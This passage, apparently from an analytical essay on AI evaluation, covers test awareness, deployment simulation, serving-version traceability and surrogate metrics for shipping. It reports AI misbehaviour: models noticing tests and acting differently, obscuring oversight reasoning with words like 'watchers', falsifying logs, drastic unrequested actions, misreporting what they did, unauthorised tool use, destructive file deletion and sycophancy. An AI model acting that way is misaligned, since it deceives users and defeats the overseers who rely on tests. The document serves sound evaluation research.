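The pooled figure for scheming tests combines results that differ widely. In 8 of the 15 tests, GPT-5.2 never stated that it was in a test, yet the detector recognised more than 99% of each test's transcripts as tests. Most of the explicit statements came from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where they appeared in 44% of transcripts. A developer who looked only for such statements would have judged those eight tests realistic.

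The researchers also had monitors rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming affected the model's decisions. The average was 72.7 in reward-hacking tests and 50.5 in scheming tests, compared with 0.08 in real conversations and 0.05 in simulated ones. These scores are a monitor's judgements about written reasoning, but OpenAI also reports that remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" had a causal effect on how often its o3 model misbehaved.

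### What similar rates can support

Simulated conversations closely match real ones, so deployment simulation is much less likely to underestimate misbehaviour as a result of the model recognising a test. But the model may still behave differently in real and simulated conversations.

Only the last reply in a simulated conversation is new, so the detector receives nearly the same text for simulated and real conversations, and some of the match is expected. The match mainly shows that the new reply and its surroundings don't reveal that the conversation is simulated.

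The remaining differences between the simulation and real use are small but probably not due to chance. In about 54 of 299,000 real conversations and 21 of 300,000 simulated ones, GPT-5.2 stated that it was being tested. Its rates on the other two measures were also slightly lower in the simulation.

Unrealistic test conditions can also affect misbehaviour when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. For example, a model that relies on its search tool will behave differently if the simulated tool fails more often than the real one. Unrealistic conditions of this general kind caused most of the largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

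Conversely, a high rate of awareness of being tested doesn't prove that a test result is wrong. As OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable, the model reasoned more and more about oversight in a test that invited it to falsify a survey. But its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

A fall in stated awareness is also hard to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in that training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI could not yet tell which. The model had also begun to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight and feedback, which researchers needed extensive manual review to spot. A monitor that looked only for words like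 "test" would miss this reasoning.

In ordinary traffic, where metagaming is rare, false flags make it look more common than it is. After checking flags by hand, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies, a quarter of the automated rate for GPT-5.2. The two samples may come from different models, so false flags may not explain the whole gap.

Deployment simulation can also forecast the rate of stated awareness. Williams and colleagues forecast a rate of 2.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 2.2. GPT-5.2's rate in production, measured with the grader they used for their forecasts, was 10.3.

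### Beam's safety tests and a public stand-in for real use

Other developers have begun to use the same comparison. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, covers the company's first open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Reflection used another model to check whether Beam mentioned being in a test, in its reasoning or its answers, both on safety tests and on prompts meant to represent deployment. Beam did so about as often on the safety tests as on the deployment prompts, except on tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Beam mentioned being in a test significantly less often than Inkling 1T, another open-weight model.

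The deployment prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They may differ from what people ask Beam. They are also an imperfect reference for Beam's agent tests, because a tool-using agent can detect cues that never appear in a chat.

Reflection expected more flags on the jailbreak tests because Beam sometimes states that the user is attempting a jailbreak, which may help it resist. I think these statements threaten the test's accuracy less than remarks about an artificial setting do, because Beam could also make them during a real jailbreak attempt.

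Reflection acknowledges that a model can be aware of a test without saying so. This problem also affects another set of its tests, in which an automated auditor gave Beam opportunities to weaken human control over it. Reflection discarded the runs in which a judge considered Beam aware of the test, but any run in which Beam noticed the test and gave no sign of it would have stayed in the results.

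### Suspicion caused by the task itself

A model may suspect a test because the environment looks fake or because the task is rare in real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Their reference for real use was how the institute's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

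They had a model summarise each real session as a task and then ran the tasks in their simulated version of Claude Code. Because the real and simulated sessions had the same tasks, any difference a model could detect had to come mainly from the environment. When models were given a pair of sessions and asked which was simulated, they did little better than guessing. The most accurate, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

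The sabotage tests were still easy to recognise in the same environment. Models often pointed out that the situations were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real sessions, and making the tools more realistic can't remove that difference.

Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task does no harm if the same tasks occur equally often in deployment, because the model would be just as suspicious there. This is a good defence of tests built from common tasks, but a much weaker one for sabotage tests, because models probably don't yet do the high-stakes work these tests involve, so there are few real sessions to compare them with.

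### More realistic tests find different failures

Ahlqvist and colleagues studied the realism of automated audits, in which one model writes the user's messages and the tool results for another. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the audit. It was only 2% when Claude Opus 4.8 was the model being tested.

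To improve the audits, the researchers had the auditor write several versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the tested model then criticised the versions and chose the most realistic one. The win rate rose to 7% for Opus 4.8, from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The audits were still clearly distinguishable from real use.

The observed behaviour also changed. GPT-5.5's original scores for concerning behaviour came largely from drastic, unrequested actions, such as emailing a regulator. The original audits provoked these actions by presenting the model with documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody it could reach. The realistic versions never set up that situation, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the available channels instead.

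Sonnet 4.6 scored worse on the realistic audits. It had refused the openly harmful requests in the original audits, but it went along with harm that was embedded in routine work in the realistic ones. A developer that used only the original audits would have worried about the wrong behaviour in both models.

Making the audits more realistic also made them drift away from the situations the researchers had asked for. GPT-5.5's scores also fell in audits that stayed on topic, so the drift doesn't explain the whole drop. When the researchers used a similar amount of computing for longer audits with several attempts, they found more concerning behaviour, but the transcripts were less realistic. That approach may be better for a stress test, though not for estimating what users will encounter.

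Before deciding how realistic a test is, a developer should put real transcripts through the same judge, because even these may not win 50% of comparisons with other real transcripts. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had a model continue them with simulated user messages and tool results. These continuations won 42% of comparisons with other real sessions, close to the 43% won by the original sessions, which were entirely real. Audits that the model wrote from scratch won 29%. The comparison used only ten original sessions.

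### Tools and a world that keeps changing

A chatbot that uses no tools needs only the conversation so far to write its next reply. An agent also needs the results that files, databases and websites return when it uses them. When a customer support agent looks up an order, the result depends on what the order database contains at that moment. By the time someone runs the test, the parcel may have arrived and the customer may have had a refund, so the same lookup could return a different result.

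Williams and colleagues describe a dilemma for developers, who often can't rebuild the old state of the world exactly. If they instead test an unreleased model on live systems, it could leak sensitive information or make damaging changes, which are the harms developers are trying to forecast.

The researchers' solution is a tool simulator, another model that writes what each tool would have returned. They tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, its coding agent. They gave the simulator four aids:

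1. The original session. If the candidate model makes the same tool call as the old model, the simulator can return the same result. If the call is similar, it can adapt the old result. It can also reproduce temporary faults, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. This aid becomes less useful as the candidate takes a different path.
2. The codebase as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there and return the actual output, as long as they need no network or other outside state.
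3. A searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions, which shows what a particular tool's output usually looks like.
4. Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

Read-only access prevents damage, but it can't show what happens after a change. If the candidate tries to delete a record on a remote service and then searches for it, the simulator has to simulate a successful deletion and then leave the record out of the search results.

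To test how realistic the simulated turns were, the researchers gave a detector based on GPT-5.4 the earlier part of a session and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without any of the four aids, it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid made the simulated turns more realistic by itself, and combining them helped more.

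GPT-5.4 had written the real version and GPT-5.5 the simulated one, so a difference in style between the models could have helped the detector identify the simulation. This makes the 49.5% more impressive.

But the figure partly depends on how good the detector is. The researchers alternated between improving the simulator's instructions and the detector's over eight rounds, so the simulator may have been tuned to avoid the clues that this detector uses. A stronger model, or the candidate itself, might detect others. The sessions also came only from traffic for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. Sessions without it would be harder to simulate, because the simulator would lack one of its most useful sources of information.

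When GPT-5.4 replied again in its own coding sessions with simulated tools, its rates of various kinds of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real sessions. This similarity is a better reason to trust the simulator than the detector's failure is, because a simulation could look real and still leave out the conditions that cause a model to misbehave.

These checks cover only the final turn of each session. In a long session, small errors in the simulated results could accumulate, and some failures of long-running models appear only after many turns.

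### Whether users get the model that was tested

Results from even a realistic test may not apply to real use if the company deploys a different system from the one it tested. Users interact with the model's weights together with its system prompt, filters, tools and the software that routes their requests. The company can change any of these without changing the model's name.

Suppose an engineer shortens the support agent's instructions after the evaluators make their forecast, and the agent starts making improper promises more often. If nobody recorded the change, the evaluators may spend weeks repairing a test that was accurate for the original system.

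*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examined whether outsiders can use public documentation from seven developers and six companies that host models to connect a safety evaluation to the system in use. It checked whether each provider identified the version it evaluated, showed users of its API (the interface through which other programs use the model) which version they were getting, and explained when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or limits earlier safety claims. None of the 13 did all three.

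The paper also reports four small probes of deployed models. They looked at:

- responses that redirect the user for safety reasons without refusing
- differences between services that offered DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model
- differences between languages within one deployment
- changes over 30 days of repeated testing, with settings meant to remove randomness

Behaviour could vary between services, over time and between languages. Differences between services and over time are more relevant here, because a single unchanged model can respond differently in two languages. But the paper could not determine what caused them, because no public information linked the deployed system to a particular evaluated version.

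Abraham and Bucknall (2026) give examples in *Silent Updates* of one name covering different systems. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in 19 months. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Hosts can also run the same weights at different numerical precisions, which can affect behaviour. Only one of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall studied disclosed the precision it used.

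All nine developers in their study offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, and seven published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to trace an API reply back to the evaluation of the system that produced it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which dated version produced the results.

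Anthropic came closest. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that it ran the evaluations on the final released version, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is sensible for finding the worst case, but those figures shouldn't be expected to match production.

Both studies examined what providers disclose, so a developer may still have complete internal records of what it tested and what it serves. But an outsider sometimes cannot tell why a model gave a surprising reply. *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two routes to a model with the same name. About one in ten refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged instructions. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden part of the service may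 have added it.

Replicate, a hosting company, already offers a partial remedy by identifying each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files that changes if they do. An evaluator who records the hash can later check whether the deployment is identical to the one tested.

Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for what a provider should do after a change. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in replies to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or the standing instructions would require a public log entry. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative, and they warn that providers could keep replies to the fixed prompts stable while behaviour changed elsewhere.

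A simpler option for a deployment team's own checks is to store the versions of the model, instructions, filters and tools with every reply it samples. If the rate of improper promises jumps on the day the instructions change, the team can rerun the test with the new instructions before concluding that the test was flawed.

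## Whether better test scores lead to better results in use

A team can test exactly the version it serves and still misjudge a change, because users may not benefit from whatever raised the score. Suppose an engineer rewords the support agent's instructions, and the grader's pass rate on test replies rises by two percentage points. An A/B test would show within a few weeks whether more tickets now stay resolved, but the team would rather skip it and ship the change today.

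That is a reasonable gamble if changes with a gain of this size nearly always help customers, but a poor one if half of them don't. Schultzberg shows how a team could establish trial-level surrogacy by estimating these odds from its own past changes.

### Learning from past changes

Each past change counts as one observation, however many customers saw it. For each change, the team needs to know how much it moved the test score and how much it moved the outcome in an A/B test. If one change raised the score by two points and the share of resolved tickets by 0.2, that ratio might be typical or peculiar to that change. With 200 changes, the team can see how closely outcomes tend to follow scores.

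The past changes have to resemble the next one. Schultzberg treats all of the changes, including the next, as random draws from one population, and he calls this the strongest assumption in his paper. For example, a record of prompt edits might not help predict what happens when the team replaces the model.

The figures in the record are also only estimates. The team measures a change's effect on the score with a limited number of test tasks, and its effect on the outcome with a limited number of customers in an A/B test, so both measurements contain sampling noise. A longer record helps the team learn how the true effects are related despite this noise, but only a more precise evaluation reduces the uncertainty about the new change.

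### Why a strong relationship can look weak

Schultzberg summarises the relationship with R², the squared correlation between the true effects. It is the share of the variation in true outcome effects that a straight-line prediction from the true score effects would explain. If a team calculates it from the measured effects instead, the result is too low:

measured R² ≈ true R² × reliability of the score effects × reliability of the outcome effects

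Reliability here means the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the measured effects, which includes noise. In Schultzberg's version of the support-agent example, the true R² is 0.6. The true score effects have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1, so their reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. The true outcome effects have a variance of 0.09 and noise adds another 0.09, so their reliability is 0.5. The team would measure an R² of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, and might abandon a useful evaluation as a result.

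The team can correct for this by subtracting the noise variance, which is the square of each measured effect's standard error. This brings 5 back to 4 and 0.18 back to 0.09. The covariance between the two effects needs no correction as long as their errors are unrelated. With the corrected variances, R² is 0.6 again.

Schultzberg tried this on simulated records of 200 changes, where the true strength of the relationship was 0.5 and there was as much noise as signal. The uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. The corrected estimates were typically off by about 0.17, so even a team with 200 A/B tests would know the strength of the relationship only roughly.

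The two kinds of error are correlated if the grader scores the same live conversations that the A/B test measures, because an easy batch of customers would raise both the score and the outcome. In another simulation, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the corrected estimate averaged 0.98 when the true value was 0.6. A team should therefore keep its test tasks separate from its A/B tests.

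### A rule for shipping, rejecting or testing

Suppose the team will accept a 10% risk of being wrong. It ships a change that has at least a 90% chance of helping customers, rejects one that has at most a 10% chance, and runs an A/B test on anything in between.

To calculate these chances, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects and the noise follow normal distributions. In his example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the share of resolved tickets by 0.05 points, and the standard error of a new score effect is 1 point. The prediction for a new change is then:

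predicted change in resolved tickets = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured gain in score − 0.5)

The 0.093 is the covariance of the two effects (0.465) divided by the variance of the measured score effects (5). An extra point on the test therefore predicts an increase of less than a tenth of a point in resolved tickets. The true effects on resolved tickets vary around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points.

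For a measured gain of 2.94 points, the predicted effect is 0.277, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero. Under a normal distribution, this leaves a 10% chance that the true effect is zero or worse, so 2.94 is the threshold for shipping. The same calculation in the other direction gives a rejection threshold of −3.02.

| Measured change in score | Predicted change in resolved tickets | Chance that the change doesn't help | Decision |
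|---|---|---|---|
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Reject |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | A/B test |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% | A/B test |
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |

The reworded instructions, with their gain of two points, would need an A/B test after all.

Under the rule in this example, about 14% of changes ship and 6% are rejected, so four out of five still go to an A/B test, even though the evaluation is fairly strongly related to the outcome. The shipped changes raise the share of resolved tickets by 0.38 points on average, compared with 0.05 for all changes, and only about 5% of them fail to help. That failure rate is below 10% because most shipped changes clear the threshold by some margin.

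With an R² of 0.3, the threshold would be 4.84 points, and the team could ship fewer than 3% of its changes without an A/B test. With an R² of 0.9, the threshold would be 1.85 points, and the team could ship 27% of them without one. The threshold also depends on the precision of the evaluation. If R² stays at 0.6 but the standard error of the score effect doubles to 2 points, the threshold rises to 5.18 points. Halving the standard error to 0.5 points lowers the threshold to 2.36 points. This requires roughly four times as many test tasks but doesn't involve customers.

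The rule limits how often a shipped change makes results worse, but not how much worse. That is tolerable when the worst likely result is a few more reopened tickets.

### How much history the rule needs

These thresholds assume that the team knows the relationship exactly. A real team has to estimate it, and the estimate can be wrong by chance. Schultzberg simulated rules with a 5% limit on the share of shipped changes that fail to help. One rule in five exceeded the limit with a history of 100 changes, and 6% did with 400. The worst rule in the simulations had an error rate of nearly 17%.

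Pooling A/B tests of different kinds of changes can create a relationship between scores and outcomes that doesn't exist within any one kind. Teams may be tempted to pool because few have run 400 tests on comparable changes. For example, if a team's prompt edits mostly lowered both scores and outcomes, while its model swaps mostly raised both, a plot of all the changes would show high scores going with good outcomes. This could happen even if the score predicted nothing among the prompt edits or among the model swaps. Schultzberg constructs a case in which R² is zero within each group and 0.81 in the pooled data.

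In a less extreme simulation, the first group had an R² of 0.72 and the second had an R² of 0.02. A rule fitted to the pooled data shipped about 10% of the changes in the second group, and 10.6% of those shipped changes failed to help, more than twice the 5% limit. A rule fitted to the second group alone would have sent every change to an A/B test.

How much a higher score matters to users can also depend on what raised it. Patel and colleagues describe a test of an industrial maintenance agent with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised the clarity score from 61% to 92% and cut hallucinations from 12% to 5%, but it left data retrieval unchanged and made the agent about a fifth slower. A change that fixed data retrieval might raise the average score by the same amount but help users far more or far less. Sorting changes by type before fitting the rule helps with this, but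 it leaves a shorter history for each type.

Even careful sorting can miss a hidden group of changes. In a simulation where one change in five came from a group with a weak and different relationship to the outcome, the estimate of R² was nearly right, but 26% of the shipped changes failed to help, exceeding the 10% limit.

### A grader that favours one version

The subtraction of noise does nothing about a grader that treats the old and new versions differently. Schultzberg's example of a real gain of 2.0 points that appears as a small loss works out as follows:

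apparent gain = 0.85 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 65 = 1.70 − 1.95 = −0.25

The factor of 0.85 reflects the grader's ordinary mistakes, which shrink the measured difference in any comparison. The second term is the three-point drop in sensitivity multiplied by the 65% of the new version's replies that are good. Although the drop is small relative to a sensitivity of 90%, it applies to nearly two thirds of all replies, whereas the real improvement affects only two in a hundred.

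A team that ran this comparison would merely send a good change to an A/B test, but the opposite bias is more dangerous. If the grader were three points more sensitive to the new style, a change that did not improve the replies would show an average gain of about 1.9 points, about two-thirds of the 2.94 needed to ship it. A model that grades its own replies could have this bias.

If the team knows only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity differ by no more than three points between versions, an apparent loss of 0.25 points could be anything from a real loss of 3.8 points to a real gain of 3.2. To narrow the range, people have to label replies from both versions. Estimating a three-point difference in sensitivity with a standard error of one point would take about 2,000 good replies from each version. That is too much labeling for every prompt edit, but reasonable for a change of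 model, where the writing style is likely to shift most.

### Headlines that nothing could clear

Schultzberg's one trial on real data covered 183 changes to Upworthy headlines. Gains in clarity barely predicted gains in clicks, with a corrected R² of 0.023. Noise could not have hidden a strong relationship, because reliability was high for both the clarity ratings (0.93) and the clicks (0.74).

At a 10% risk limit, a headline would have needed a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship. The rule therefore sent all 183 changes to an A/B test. This is the right result when the score carries almost no information, and a team that shipped on better ratings alone would have been close to guessing.

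But the study can't show how well evaluations of AI products work, because its test wasn't designed to predict the outcome. It also provides little evidence about each kind of headline change, because Schultzberg had only 9 to 27 examples of each. The rule didn't approve any changes for shipping, so the study couldn't test whether changes the rule approves turn out well. The evidence for that part of the method comes entirely from simulations, which mostly draw their data from the same normal distributions that the rule assumes.

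### Ten versions of a bank's support agent

More encouraging evidence comes from the bank Nubank. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) compared test scores with business results for an agent that answers customers who ask where their new card is. Automated graders first checked ten versions of the agent for faults such as failing to look up the delivery data or writing overly long replies. The team then A/B tested each version against the bank's older system.

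The main outcome was the transactional net promoter score, which comes from asking customers right after a contact how likely they are to recommend the service. The two versions that improved most on the tests cut the average failure rate by 20 to 25 points and had the largest gains in this score, 37 points. One version hardly improved on the tests, and its customers were hardly more satisfied. The share of customers who solved their problem without a human also followed the test results.

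On four of the evaluations, the graders agreed with the majority of three human analysts only 73% to 89% of the time. That fits Schultzberg's analysis, in which a mediocre grader can still track outcomes if it makes the same mistakes on every version.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that their way of working "reliably predicts production impact", but I think the evidence is weaker than that. They measured every version against the same old system, which could search a knowledge base and call a human but couldn't look up a delivery or replace a card. Later versions could do both, an improvement that graders and customers would probably notice. A relationship that holds across large improvements may not hold for small ones, such as when a team that already has a good agent is deciding whether to change its instructions slightly. The versions also built on one another, so they are not ten independent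 changes.

The gain in satisfaction for each point cut from failures varied widely across the bank's agents. An agent for overdue debts cut its failures by only 3.5 points but gained 40 points in satisfaction. An agent that answers questions about credit limits cut its failures by 15 points on one evaluation and 11 on another, yet gained only 4.5 points in satisfaction. The card agent gained roughly 1.6 points of satisfaction for each point cut from failures. A forecaster who applied that ratio to the other two would have expected gains of about 6 points for the debt agent and about 20 for the credit-limit agent. The evaluations differ between agents, so their points are not strictly comparable, but a real team would be tempted to make the same extrapolation.

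Satisfaction is also an incomplete outcome. Gupta and colleagues point out that a support agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult or angry customers to a human. Fewer customers would then solve their problem without human help. Schultzberg's rule in its simple form handles one outcome at a time, so a team that uses it has to choose one that the agent can't improve by avoiding hard cases.

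*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compared several ways of training another support agent in a nine-day randomised trial with 19,118 customers. One version had learned to imitate the style of human operators. In pre-deployment tests, it matched the intent of their replies better than a version trained on company policy, but it also made up more facts. The trial tested whether it was more helpful to customers.

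The version the team eventually selected had the highest automation rate, 84.4%, and only 0.9% of its replies contained a critical error, compared with 2.8% for the imitator. A team that looked only at intent would have picked the wrong agent, while the count of invented facts was a useful warning. This single comparison can't establish how well either score predicts outcomes in general, but it suggests keeping such scores separate, because an average could have hidden the problem.

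### Outcomes that go missing

A team that follows such a rule stops collecting outcomes for the changes it ships or rejects. In the support-agent example, the team sees outcomes only for changes with a measured effect between −3.02 and +2.94 points.

Higher scores can stop predicting better outcomes above that range. Engineers who know what the grader rewards may make changes that satisfy it, such as adding a polite summary of company policy to every reply. Scores would rise, but tickets would reopen as often as before. Each change would clear the threshold, so nobody would run the A/B test that could show it hadn't helped.

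Schultzberg proves that the remaining A/B tests can't rule this out. Whatever their results, the share of shipped changes that fail to help could be anything from zero to 100%. More data from the middle range wouldn't change this unless we assume that the same relationship continues outside it.

He also simulated the problem with a team that considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period onwards, true score gains above two points slightly reduce the benefit to customers. The team still ships about 19 changes per period, but the share that fail to help rises to 31% (about six changes), three times the promised limit. A monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulations.

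The same gap affects teams that have never used a formal rule, because most run an A/B test only after a change has done well in some informal check. Their history therefore leaves out the changes that scored badly. Schultzberg's correction can then make the relationship look stronger than it is, although a narrow range of scores usually makes it look weaker. The calculation fails if the scores in the history vary less than the noise he subtracts, and in one of his examples it returns an R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6. A team can correct this statistically if it knows exactly what the old check was, but that is hard if the check was an engineer's impression that a change "looked promising".

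Nubank's data have this gap too, because the bank used test scores to drop unpromising versions before any customer saw them. Gupta and colleagues did not describe subtracting noise, so this breakdown may not apply to their results. Still, those results can't show whether the discarded versions would have done badly with customers.

### Random audits

The remedy is to randomly select some of the changes that the rule would have shipped anyway and A/B test them. If engineers chose which changes to test, they might pick the ones they doubted or the ones they were proud of, and neither group would represent the rest. In the support-agent example, the tested changes should raise the share of resolved tickets by 0.38 points on average. If the average gain is close to zero, higher test scores no longer predict more resolved tickets.

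In the simulation, an audit of 40% of shipped changes detected the break in 96% of cases, typically three and a half periods after it began. The team then went back to testing everything, which cut the number of harmful changes shipped after the break from 59 to 23. Audits find a problem only after it has affected some customers. If a period were a quarter of a year, the team would need most of a year to notice the break.

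Auditing requires a moderate number of extra A/B tests. Of 150 changes, the rule spares the team about 29 tests, and auditing 40% of the changes shipped on test scores alone adds back 8. Audits don't delay changes, because the team ships each audited change to most customers immediately and keeps a small random group on the old version for comparison. A lower audit rate would also work but would take longer, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate as an open question. The rate is hardest to choose for a team that ships few changes on test scores alone, because it would have to audit most of them to learn anything, and the rule was already saving it few tests.

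Rejected changes are more awkward to audit. To find out whether it is rejecting good changes, the team would have to give some customers a version it expects to be worse. For a reworded prompt, that might mean a few extra reopened tickets, which many companies would accept.

### Models that never reach users

A developer that withholds a whole model also never sees how it would have done in use, and it can't find out by releasing a random share of the models that fail. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case so far. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

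The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. An audit would mean giving this model to real users to count how often it deceived them or took a step they hadn't authorised. Some of those steps could be impossible to undo, and they might affect people who hadn't agreed to use the model.

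Schultzberg's rule would be unsuitable here even if the ethics were simpler. It treats all failures to help as equal, but a 10% chance of harm is much more serious when the harm is a deleted database. The rule also needs a long history of comparable changes. OpenAI's deployment simulation study covered four releases in about seven months. At that pace, 100 releases would take more than a decade, and the early models would have little in common with the late ones.

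Because GPT-6.1 Astra was withheld, nobody will learn directly whether it would have misbehaved in use as much as the tests suggested. The decision to withhold it could still be right. A developer doesn't need proof that a model is dangerous before holding it back, and a needless delay usually does less harm than a serious failure.

The developer can get some indirect evidence by running a deployment simulation with the withheld model, since no user will read the replies. If the model also misreports its actions more often than its predecessor on these ordinary requests, the test result was probably not caused by strange prompts. To check for unauthorised actions, the developer would need simulated tools, and the result would depend on how realistic they were. Neither simulation shows what would have happened to users, but both could reveal a badly mistaken test.

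Staff could also try the model under close supervision, with a person approving each action before it takes effect. They would count the actions the model attempted, since the supervisor would stop the harmful ones. This still carries some risk, because a model that uses unsafe tools without permission can do damage inside a company too. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that development has to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it", as Ray reported.

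Models that pass can reveal the opposite error, which is that the tests are too lenient. This is the case if a later model scores well on the same tests of deception but then deceives users more often than its predecessor did. A developer can therefore find out over time whether it is releasing models it should have held back, but it has no comparable way to check its decisions not to release a model.

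## Turning failures seen in use into new tests

When a released model fails in a way that no one predicted from testing, the developer can at least put the next model in the same situation before release. Building a test to do this takes more work than saving the conversation that went wrong.

### From one bad refund to a test

Suppose a customer argues with the support agent for six messages, and the agent then promises a refund that company policy forbids. The evaluators first restore the conversation up to the bad reply, the agent's instructions at the time, and the data the order database returned. They then rerun the same agent from that point many times, because one rerun may go well by luck. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar test, built from real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without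 permission. Researchers cut each session just before that step and had models choose the next action again. The models chose a destructive action less than half the time.

Next, the evaluators decide what kind of failure they have seen. They can write a test for "gives way on policy when a customer keeps arguing", whereas "refunded a late kettle" is too narrow and "bad customer service" is too broad. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent that Wu runs with the help of an AI model. Wu first sorted the incidents by which job or file had failed, but dropped that scheme because the same fault kept appearing in unrelated places. Two days after Wu repaired one bug in a single place, it turned up in eight others.

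The evaluators then write variants with other products, sums of money and styles of arguing. They also need cases in which the customer is owed a refund, because otherwise an agent that refused every refund would get a perfect score. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a paper on improving small language models with their production failures, uses sets of cases that cover at least three categories of failure, with a correct answer for each case. It adds a second set of cases that the model had handled well, 30% to 100% as large as the first, to detect whether a repair makes the model worse elsewhere.

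If the old agent passes all the variants, the variants no longer contain whatever caused the failure. Wu checks software guards in a similar way, by putting a fault back to see whether the guard detects it. This exposed 67 checks that had tested nothing for months. With a language model, evaluators need to run each variant repeatedly. An agent that fails a variant 30% of the time will pass a single run 70% of the time, but will pass ten in a row only about 3% of the time.

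The evaluators also keep some cases away from anyone who trains the agent or edits its instructions. They should hold back whole incidents, because a test case that only rewords a training example is nearly the same as that example. In its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data.

Finally, the deployment team checks whether agent versions that score better on the test make fewer improper promises in production. If the failure rate on the test falls from 30% to 5% while the production rate stays at 60 per 100,000 replies, the test variants have probably missed what leads the agent to make these promises in real conversations.

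### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of why it launched the update anyway.

Most of the evidence before launch was favourable. The update did well on tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch covered mostly harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. The only warning came from experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

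OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process. The company therefore had to weigh a few people's unease against good scores and happy users. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test used evidence from real users, but it gave a misleading result because it measured whether people liked the replies. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used as a reward signal in training. A test that measures approval can't show that a model's replies are too geared toward winning it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes may have combined to cause the sycophancy, though each had looked beneficial alone.

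The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) credit users' complaints on social media with exposing the problem, but warn that social media mostly reveals the kinds of failure that go viral.

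Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over issues such as deception or personality, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was its testers' judgement. For some releases, it planned an earlier trial with users who volunteer to give feedback.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported results for the next major model. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in randomly sampled replies became 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users. The test-set and live results agree well, and developers rarely publish both together.

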